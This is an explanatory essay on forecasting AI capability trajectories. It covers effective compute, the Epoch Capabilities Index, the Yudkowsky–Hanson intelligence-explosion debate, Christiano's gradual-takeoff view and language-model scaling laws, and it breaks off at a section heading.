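# Predicting the path of AI capabilities beyond the claim that they will increase

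## What a capability forecast has to state

AI capability forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Research institutes, economists and AI developers publish such forecasts, using test results, spending on chips and, more recently, measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research. Some forecasts name a year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Others predict a capability trajectory, which is the path of some measure of AI ability over time, including its level, speed and shape. Nearly all forecasters expect capabilities to keep rising, but they disagree about how fast, and about whether AI that helps to build better AI will speed up progress.

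A forecast that says only that capabilities will increase ranks future systems above present ones without stating how far above. It would come true whether the next decade brought slightly better spelling correction or machines that outperform every living scientist. To predict how fast capabilities will increase, a forecaster must also state the size of the gap between systems. To claim that progress is accelerating, and that this year's gain exceeds last year's, the forecaster must measure both gains in the same unit.

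To be refutable, a forecast needs a measure, a rate, a shape, a date and an error range. The forecast by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has all five. They measure capability with a score computed from AI models' results on 38 benchmarks (standardised tests for AI). The best available model's score had risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended that rise in a straight line to predict a score of about 4.4 for the best model in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Their 95% interval for the rate was 0.45 to 0.67 units a year.

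The interval covers only uncertainty about the slope of the line and assumes that the line stays straight. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to data up to September 2024, the extrapolation fell slightly short of the next year's results, probably because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out that month. Ho and colleagues also noted that slower growth in computing power, or AI that speeds up AI research, could bend the line in future. Both concern the inputs to progress, so a forecaster has to examine those inputs to defend a particular shape for the trend.

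### Effective compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents the inputs to AI capabilities as a dependency graph. Capabilities depend on data, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and the quality of the algorithms. The algorithms improve through the work of researchers, part of which AI now does, and through two more kinds of compute. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, and inference compute is used to run finished models, here as research assistants.

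Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If this year's methods need a third as many operations as last year's to reach the same capability, a model trained with 10^25 operations today is as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^25 operations a year ago.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) estimates yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three trends from the past decade. Each year, chips delivered about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spent about 2.5 times as many dollars, and algorithms became about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

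The hardware part of this may already be growing more slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, that additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, whereas the chip and spending factors together would give 3.75 times a year.

Estimates of the algorithmic factor differ much more. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That comes to about 2.5 times a year. Ho and colleagues arrive at about 6 times a year, from the equation

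*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability score, *F* its training compute, *k* the amount of score that extra compute buys and *b* the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* then rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the LLaMA 2 family by itself implies a factor of 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 family a factor of 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no gain at all) to 50. With 6 in place of 3, effective compute grows more than twentyfold a year instead of tenfold.

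### Better software on the same chips

A company can raise its effective compute by adding chips or by getting more out of the chips it already owns. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises effective compute as much as doubling training compute does. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed constant, better algorithms alone would add around 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), which is more than half of the recent 0.55 units a year. This assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements at the same pace without a growing supply of chips to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has depended on continued growth in compute in the past.

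Software improvements contribute to further improvements sooner than hardware improvements do, because a better algorithm needs no new factory and the next model can use it on existing chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives examples of how long this loop takes. It takes decades when AI helps design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, and months when AI improves pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. A scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions, can change in seconds.

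This is why people who study AI that improves AI focus on the software feedback loop, in which better algorithms, data and code make AI better at finding further improvements while the stock of chips stays fixed. Even a loop with a short cycle can produce little improvement. Ord expects that a model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would soon run out of gains if nothing else about it changed, because scaffolds are a tiny fraction of what goes into better AI research.

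### Why speed depends on the scale

Genewein and colleagues think tenfold growth in effective compute could come with linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between. That uncertainty is partly about the world and partly a result of the scale chosen to measure capability, as the example of chess shows.

In the Elo rating system for chess players and programs, a lead of *d* points gives the stronger side odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1. Suppose the best program gains 50 Elo points a year and keeps playing an unchanging opponent that started at the same rating. The program's progress is linear in Elo but exponential in odds, because each year's 50 points multiply its odds of beating the opponent by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, which is growth of 33% a year. After eight years the program leads by 400 points and its odds are 10 to 1. After sixteen years they are 100 to 1. The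 percentage of decisive games it wins rises from 50% at the start to 91% after eight years and 99% after sixteen, so on that measure progress slows almost to a stop.

Ord uses chess to show that researchers can mislead themselves through their choice of scale. Papers have reported that chess AI improves "only linearly", in contrast to other fields, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs improve exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Odds have a natural zero and a direct meaning, but they measure only success against opponents. Few people would say that a program with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a grandmaster understands chess a thousand times as well. Elo treats equal rating gaps as equal steps, and the only justification for this is that it feels natural to chess players.

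A change of scale leaves the order of the programs alone. It leaves dates alone too: the program reaches odds of 10 to 1 in year eight, however anyone draws the axis. So a forecast of when some system will pass a stated test is sturdier than a forecast that progress will accelerate, which can be true on one axis and false on another. (Ord shows that a finite-time singularity, growth to infinity by a fixed date, also survives a switch to a logarithmic scale.)

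### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Unlike chess, general AI ability has no single kind of contest with a single kind of result, and any one benchmark covers only a short stretch of the range. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Epoch AI lists a score of 7% for Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, and 92% for GPT-4, which left little room to measure improvement beyond GPT-4. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 87%. Neither test is useful for comparing Falcon-7B with GPT-5, but GPT-4 and several other models were tested on both, and their results show how much harder the competition problems are.

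The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41 benchmarks through overlaps of this kind. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who suppose that every result follows one formula:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of the model, D_b the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b a slope that is steep when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73% and a model two units above it 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results, which in the original paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models. The fit doesn't use release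 dates or training compute, so the roughly straight rise over time isn't built into the method.

The formula does not fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty, for example, changes none of the predicted scores. Epoch AI sets the zero and unit by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 15% gap between those values therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, and a single value means nothing by itself. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a step from 140 to 150. That equality depends on the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow such a shape. A different S-shaped curve could put the models in much the same order with different gaps between them. Even a steady climb in points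 can accompany exponential growth in something else, as in chess. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time.

A single overall score also hides differences between kinds of ability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Small gaps are unreliable anyway, because each new batch of results can shift the scores of older models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that interval equals about half a year of progress at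 14 points a year, the rate at which the best score has risen since September 2024. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, has since changed the index's statistical method to give such intervals a sounder basis.

Trends over several years are easier to distinguish from this noise, but errors are still possible. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues found the same acceleration, but their method also detected acceleration, on average, 38% of the time in artificial data that had none. They also concede that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Reasoning models are strong in these areas, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from the choice of tests.

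Their own forecast has been too low so far. It converts to roughly 13 index points a year, with a range of 11 to 16. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, 24 points above GPT-5 after about fifteen months, or 19 points a year. That rate is crude because it uses only two endpoints, and the index has changed in the meantime, but it is above the forecast's range, which allowed for error in the slope but not for the trend speeding up or slowing down.

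A forecaster could also choose a measure that needs no benchmarks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Companies can use it to forecast how strong a model will be at that point. It leaves out what the model learns later, during reinforcement learning, when models learn to solve science problems and write code. If one forecaster extrapolates loss and another the ECI, both could predict their own measure correctly and still disagree about how fast AI is improving.

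### Three shapes of growth

After settling on a scale, the forecaster has to choose a curve. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. All three columns below start at 100 and gain 10 in the first year. The last column extends an example from Ord in which the growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on.

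| Year | Linear (+10 a year) | Exponential (+10% a year) | Super-exponential (+10%, +20%, +30% …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 240 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 360 |
| 6 | 160 | 177 | 577 |

Some super-exponential curves reach infinity by a fixed date. Ord's does not, however long it runs.

The linear and exponential columns differ by one point after two years and three points after three, which is too little to detect with a measure such as the ECI, whose error is several points. By year six, the super-exponential column is more than three times either of the others. A forecaster who waits to identify the shape of growth from the data may therefore learn it only after most of the growth has happened. The alternative is to argue for a shape in advance, based on an explanation of how one improvement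 in AI leads to the next.

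## The 2008 debate over whether self-improving software can be extrapolated

People who explain how one improvement in AI could lead to the next usually start from an argument that is sixty years old. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
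2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The premises support the claim that the machine could design a better one, but not the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor builds one that is 5 points better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than its maker, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good needed a further premise, that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to find. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the name "proportionality thesis" to a version of this premise, the thesis that a given increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can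 design.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines whether that premise holds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the return from each round and how long that return takes to arrive.

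Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI by the *k* they imply. On one view, self-improvement fizzles because its returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. A million units of work would then yield 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting those would add only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. On another view, *k* is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky himself thinks *k* is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, so a single project could leave everyone else behind. He calls this "foom". He and Hanson argued about it in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

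### Trends that unchanging brains produced

Yudkowsky's main reason for distrusting past trends is that the same kind of brain produced all of them. People invented farming, science and computers, but none of these inventions let them speed up their neurons or redesign their memory. But if a program that can rewrite itself finds a better way to store and retrieve memories, it can install that method and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

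In the 2008 exchange, he compared this to a bond that pays $10 of interest each year. If the investor spends the interest, the total received rises in a straight line, from $10 to $20 to $30. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the total grows exponentially. The bond pays the same rate in both cases, but extending the straight line would give the wrong total from the first year of reinvestment.

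He did the same with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. In his example, human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the following ones 9 and then 4.5, and speed would reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that prediction. He thinks better algorithms will matter more than faster chips, and by 2008 he was already calling this version of the argument naive. He keeps only the qualitative claim that faster engineers should beat a trend set by slower ones. Minds running a million times faster than ours could fit the time from Socrates's birth to Turing's death into 21 hours, and he finds it absurd that they would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

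They might, though, if building factories and waiting for experiments took up most of the 18 months, and Yudkowsky accepts that fast thinkers would also need fast tools. His example shows that the trend depends on who does the research, but not how much the trend would change.

Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. They had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When the bank abandoned that goal to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the old relation shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists should model the underlying causes of such a relation before using it to predict the effects of a new policy. Yudkowsky sees Moore's law as the same kind of surface relation.

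### How narrow is the range for smooth growth?

In 2008 Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim about what would replace the old trends. He predicted that a self-improving AI would either stall or pull far ahead within weeks or hours. In the exchange with Hanson, he wrote that smooth growth at a speed people could follow would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". He argued that feeding research back into the researcher amplifies any imbalance, so the process dies out if improvements yield slightly too little and runs away if they yield slightly too much.

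The mathematics doesn't bear this out. Take a quantity *y* whose growth depends on its present level:

d*y*/d*t* = *y*^*p*

With *p* equal to 1, growth is exponential, and with *p* above 1, *y* reaches infinity in finite time. But with *p* between 0 and 1, *y* neither stalls nor explodes. If *p* is one half and *y* starts at 1, it reaches 4 at time 2, 36 at time 10 and 121 at time 20. It keeps rising for ever at a falling percentage rate. Exponential growth does need exactly the right exponent. Smooth growth that never explodes is possible over a whole range of them. (Economists have a fuller equation for research, in which the returns to research effort play a similar part.)

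A reader of Yudkowsky's posts objected that someone who can't predict quantities can't rule out a takeoff lasting six months. Yudkowsky's second defence was that an astronomer can be unsure of an asteroid's path and still know that few of the possible paths hit the Earth. Likewise, he argued, the speeds that people can comfortably follow are a small part of all possible speeds, so an AI will probably be much slower or much faster than that.

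This would be a good argument if the AI's speed were drawn at random. But people build the AI, improve it for years and supply its chips, so its progress starts at human speed and has to pass through the speeds people can follow. It is unclear how long it stays there. Yudkowsky is much less definite in the 2013 report, where he allows that the period of self-improvement before superintelligence might last "months or years, or days or seconds". He also accepts that some minds would improve themselves slowly and steadily, though he expects the range of such minds to be narrow. His claim concerns a program that improves itself without outside help, so it isn't refuted by the fact that AI already does part of AI research without an intelligence explosion.

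Yudkowsky thought nobody could forecast dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted that human-level AI would arrive when supercomputers matched the brain's computing power. Supercomputers reached that point in 2008, some years earlier than Moravec had predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky hoped instead to answer a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI would stop near the human level. To do this, a researcher would write down many possible growth curves, discard those that contradict history, and see what the rest have in common.

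### Diminishing returns

Several readers of the 2008 posts objected that a program which optimises itself soon runs out of improvements. Yudkowsky himself used the standard example, an optimising compiler, which turns source code into fast machine code. A programmer can run the compiler on its own source code and get a compiler that works, say, 50% faster. But the faster compiler applies the same optimisations, so when it compiles itself again it produces the same program, and the process ends after one round. The process can continue only if an improvement makes the program better at finding improvements, which extra speed alone doesn't do here.

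Yudkowsky's best evidence that an AI that does research would be different comes from human evolution. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He argues that if every small gain in intelligence required multiplying the effort, the brain would have had to grow far more, or evolution would have slowed down.

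Hanson replied that a factor of four is far from enough to show that returns don't diminish. As in chess, there is also a problem of scale. No agreed unit exists for the difference in intelligence between a chimpanzee and a person, so Yudkowsky can't say how much intelligence a brain four times as large added, or whether returns held up. He can rule out the extreme view that each step needs a hundred times more brain, but everything he cites is compatible with milder diminishing returns.

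Chess programs give Yudkowsky some support. With the program held constant, each further step in Elo rating requires multiplying the computing power, as the pessimists would expect. But programs also improved. According to the figures in his report, IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second. Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor doing 2.4 billion, about 500 points more with a fifth of the computing power. Human programmers made these improvements, so the gains show that better methods existed but leave open whether a program could have found them.

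The evidence from science as a whole favours the pessimists. Yudkowsky himself suspects that in many fields exponentially growing investment produces a roughly constant amount of progress each year. He thinks this is because research communities get worse at using each researcher about as fast as they add new ones. He also mentions another explanation, that later discoveries are harder. A single AI could escape the first problem but not the second. Much of the dispute over *k* depends on which explanation is right, and he offers no measurement that would distinguish them.

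### Hanson's case from economic history

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then gave the closest real case he knew. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood the computer, the century's most powerful invention, earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. In the early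 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have enabled Engelbart to succeed, because effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because the mouse made people quicker at using computers but didn't change their brains. The distinction is fair, but it weakens the example only as evidence about AI that redesigns its own thinking. AI that works as a better tool for human researchers is much more like Engelbart's case.

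Hanson saw history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before: animal brains from about 600 million years ago, humans from 2 million, farming from 10,000 and industry from 200. From the spacing and size of these jumps, he estimated that another was perhaps overdue, and that the world economy would then double every week to every month. It now doubles every 15 to 25 years. The two men therefore both expected a huge acceleration, but disagreed about whether it would happen inside one project or across an economy, and about what kind of evidence could answer that question.

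Hanson's rule was to test ideas "near", where data are plentiful, before applying them "far". He argued that new abstractions are too easy to invent, and that forecasters should prefer those that hundreds of researchers have already checked against data, such as the economic theory of growth. Psychologists have found support for a related practice, the outside view. People predict a project's length better when they ask how long similar projects took than when they imagine the details of their own.

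Yudkowsky accepts the outside view, which predicts from similar past cases, for Christmas shopping, because this year's shopping closely resembles last year's. For AI, everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of past cases. Hanson chose farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and one online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", none of which has come true. This is a serious difficulty for Hanson, because his preferred set contains four events and nothing in economic history shows that it is the right one.

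Yudkowsky asked whether chips would have improved on the same schedule if, in 1970, it had become possible to run a researcher of human ability on that year's computers. Hanson pointed to one of his own papers, which put computer-based workers into one of the simplest standard growth models and treated labour as a single quantity combining the number of workers, their hours and their speed of thought. Yudkowsky objected that these aren't interchangeable, since a hundred programmers can't do in one year what one programmer can do in a hundred years. He also asked how many changes Hanson could make to a standard model before it stopped being a tested one.

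Hanson answered that the simplest version of a model should use one total for labour. That is reasonable for an economy in which thinking speed hardly varies, but it is a weak basis for predicting one in which thinking speed changes. Testing the model on past economies can't reveal the error, because none of them had fast minds. Yudkowsky's models fit the past no worse than Hanson's, but they share the defect he complained of, since many other models would fit the same past.

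Hanson listed conditions that affect whether one project could leave the rest behind. Competitors end up close together when information leaks, when they share standards, and when quality depends on many small choices rather than a few crucial ones. He argued that early life on Earth eliminated every rival form, whereas farming and industry spread, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added another factor, how quickly a competitor can use its output as input. He also pointed out that AI projects in 2008 could usefully copy very little from one another.

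So far Hanson has done better on this point. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 are about two points apart, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate. This kind of lead could still grow if AI came to do most of the research, which is the stage Yudkowsky's prediction was about.

### Christiano's gradual automation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, thinks AI will speed up research gradually before it can do all of the research itself. Long before an AI can replace a researcher, a less capable one can write some of the researcher's code, and people will pay for it because even that is valuable. If he is right, a forecaster should be able to see the acceleration begin and estimate its pace from earlier trends.

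Scott Alexander summarises the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* and gives Christiano's prediction in terms of world output. Output now grows nearly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double within four years (19% a year) before it ever doubles within one (100% a year). People call this a "slow takeoff", although a four-year doubling would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

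Alexander supports the idea with a chart of British output, which rises smoothly through the Industrial Revolution. But a national total would look smooth even if one industry jumped, because it adds up thousands of them. Early automation of AI research would happen inside a few companies and might not show up in output statistics for years. Christiano's general point that worse versions come first is better evidence for his view than the chart is.

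Even so, a gradual rise in automation can produce a sudden rise in speed. Suppose AI does some share of research tasks instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs twice as fast when the share is 50%, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. If AI developers took a decade to reach 90% and a year to get from there to 99%, most of the acceleration would come in that last year. A forecaster could have seen from the earlier trend that something was happening, but would still have needed to know how hard the last tasks were. Measurements of these shares inside AI companies began to appear only in 2026.

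### Evidence that could settle it

Christiano's forecast is the easiest to refute, because it would be wrong if world output doubled in one year before it had ever doubled over four years. Hanson said in 2008 that he couldn't recall a small team that had suddenly gained great power through tools that improved one another. A clear example of such a team would count against his view, and so would an AI project whose lead kept widening even though its rivals could see and copy its work.

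Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. Evolution took far longer over the first stage than the second, so roughly equal stages would mean that the problem had become harder for engineers when it had not for evolution. He would conclude that the engineers had reached the *erectus* level by a method that didn't generalise, just as chess programs play well but can do nothing else. The prediction is hard to use because nobody can say which AI system was the equivalent of *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky also reports that chess programs improved faster once their programmers began to publish the code, which moved him towards Hanson's position and made him take a shared, economy-wide takeoff more seriously.

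In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. Yudkowsky argued that this looked more like his picture than Hanson's, because one company had used a fairly simple method to pass through the whole range of human skill in days, without relying on many small insights built up by a large community.

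Those who expect gradual progress reply that computer Go was not a competitive industry. A strong Go program earned almost nothing, so academics and hobbyists had written the best ones on small budgets. DeepMind had far more money, chips and researchers, and could make years of progress at once. In an industry where many companies already spend heavily, one of them has usually made the easy improvements already.

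The reply explains well why progress jumped in calendar time, but it does less to explain why the method was so simple, which was the problem for Hanson's view. AlphaGo Zero also isn't an example of recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. Its play improved, and better play gave it better games to learn from, but its learning method stayed as DeepMind's researchers had written it.

The reply also qualifies the gradual view: progress should be smooth where people are already investing heavily, but jumps should still occur in abilities that few people have tried to build. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which they would give different odds, and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

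## Scaling laws: predicting a model before it is trained

Christiano and Yudkowsky had no formula for predicting whether an AI would win that gold medal, so each had to rely on judgement. A company that plans to train a large language model can calculate a narrower forecast of the model's performance. It trains a series of small models, measures how their performance improves with size, and extends the trend to the planned size. The formula for such a trend is called a scaling law.

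### Training loss

During pretraining, a language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. At an average loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

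Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along power laws. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, provided the model had enough data. Increasing training compute tenfold cut it by about 11%, provided the researchers divided that compute well between a larger model and longer training. The trends held over more than a millionfold range.

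Most other design choices mattered little. Models of equal size reached losses within a few percent of one another even when their ratio of width to depth differed by a factor of 40. Because of this, a developer can fit the power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, to small models and extend it to a large one. To predict the loss in two years, a forecaster must also predict how much compute companies will use by then, because the law doesn't include time.

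### How Chinchilla corrected the first law

A developer with more compute can train a larger model or train the same model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of the extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times as large and the training text only 1.8 times as long. Developers took a similar approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

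Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They used three methods, one of which was to fit this formula:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

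For Gopher, the second term is 0.052 and the third is 0.251, so the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Too little text accounts for about five sixths of the loss that a larger model or more text could have removed. The team therefore trained a new model, Chinchilla, with roughly the same compute but only 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its second and third terms are 0.083 and 0.163, for a loss of 1.94. Compared with Gopher, the smaller size adds 0.03 to the loss and the extra text removes 0.09.

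The difference raises the typical probability of the right token only slightly, from 13.6% to 14.4%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because of how they scheduled training. Developers gradually shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters over a run, and the final loss is lowest when this schedule matches the run's length. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for every model, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than shorter runs with their own schedules would have reached. This made training on less text look less effective than it is. Many of their models were also very small. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations at 10^21 operations, with models of 4.7 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The smaller model, which followed Hoffmann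 and colleagues' recommendation, finished with the lower loss.

A scaling law can fit its data closely over an enormous range and still be a poor guide to the next model. Hoffmann's formula has weaknesses too. For Gopher's compute, it gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, while the team's other two methods give between 60 and 70 billion. The reported interval for one of its exponents, 0.454 to 0.455, excludes the 0.49 and 0.50 that the other methods gave. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on a partial reconstruction of the data, found the intervals implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curve in the trend, so extrapolating from small models gave a different result than extrapolating from larger ones.

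The formula shows how quickly returns diminish. Halving the two terms that a developer can reduce takes a model 7.7 times as large and 12 times as much training text, which requires about 91 times the compute. For Chinchilla, that would lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.81.

Developers often summarise the result as 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Many companies now train small models on far more text per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

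### Predictions that developers made in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of this kind. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a power law with a constant term to the losses of models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss fell on the predicted curve in the report's graph, but the report gives no figure for the error.

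The Marin project, which develops open models, registered a forecast for the final loss of its largest Delphi model before training it, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from the series. The forecast was based on runs with one three-hundredth of the compute and was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

OpenAI also tried to predict one of GPT-4's abilities, solving the short Python programming problems in HumanEval. It forecast how often GPT-4 would succeed, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

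The method worked only on problems that the small models could sometimes solve, because it extrapolates the logarithm of the success rate, which is minus infinity when the rate is zero. OpenAI therefore had no forecast for the hardest problems, which would have been the most informative about new abilities. It also published no advance prediction for the exams in the same report, such as the simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth.

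Performance on one task, Hindsight Neglect, reversed its earlier trend. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, even if it turned out badly. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did much better. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

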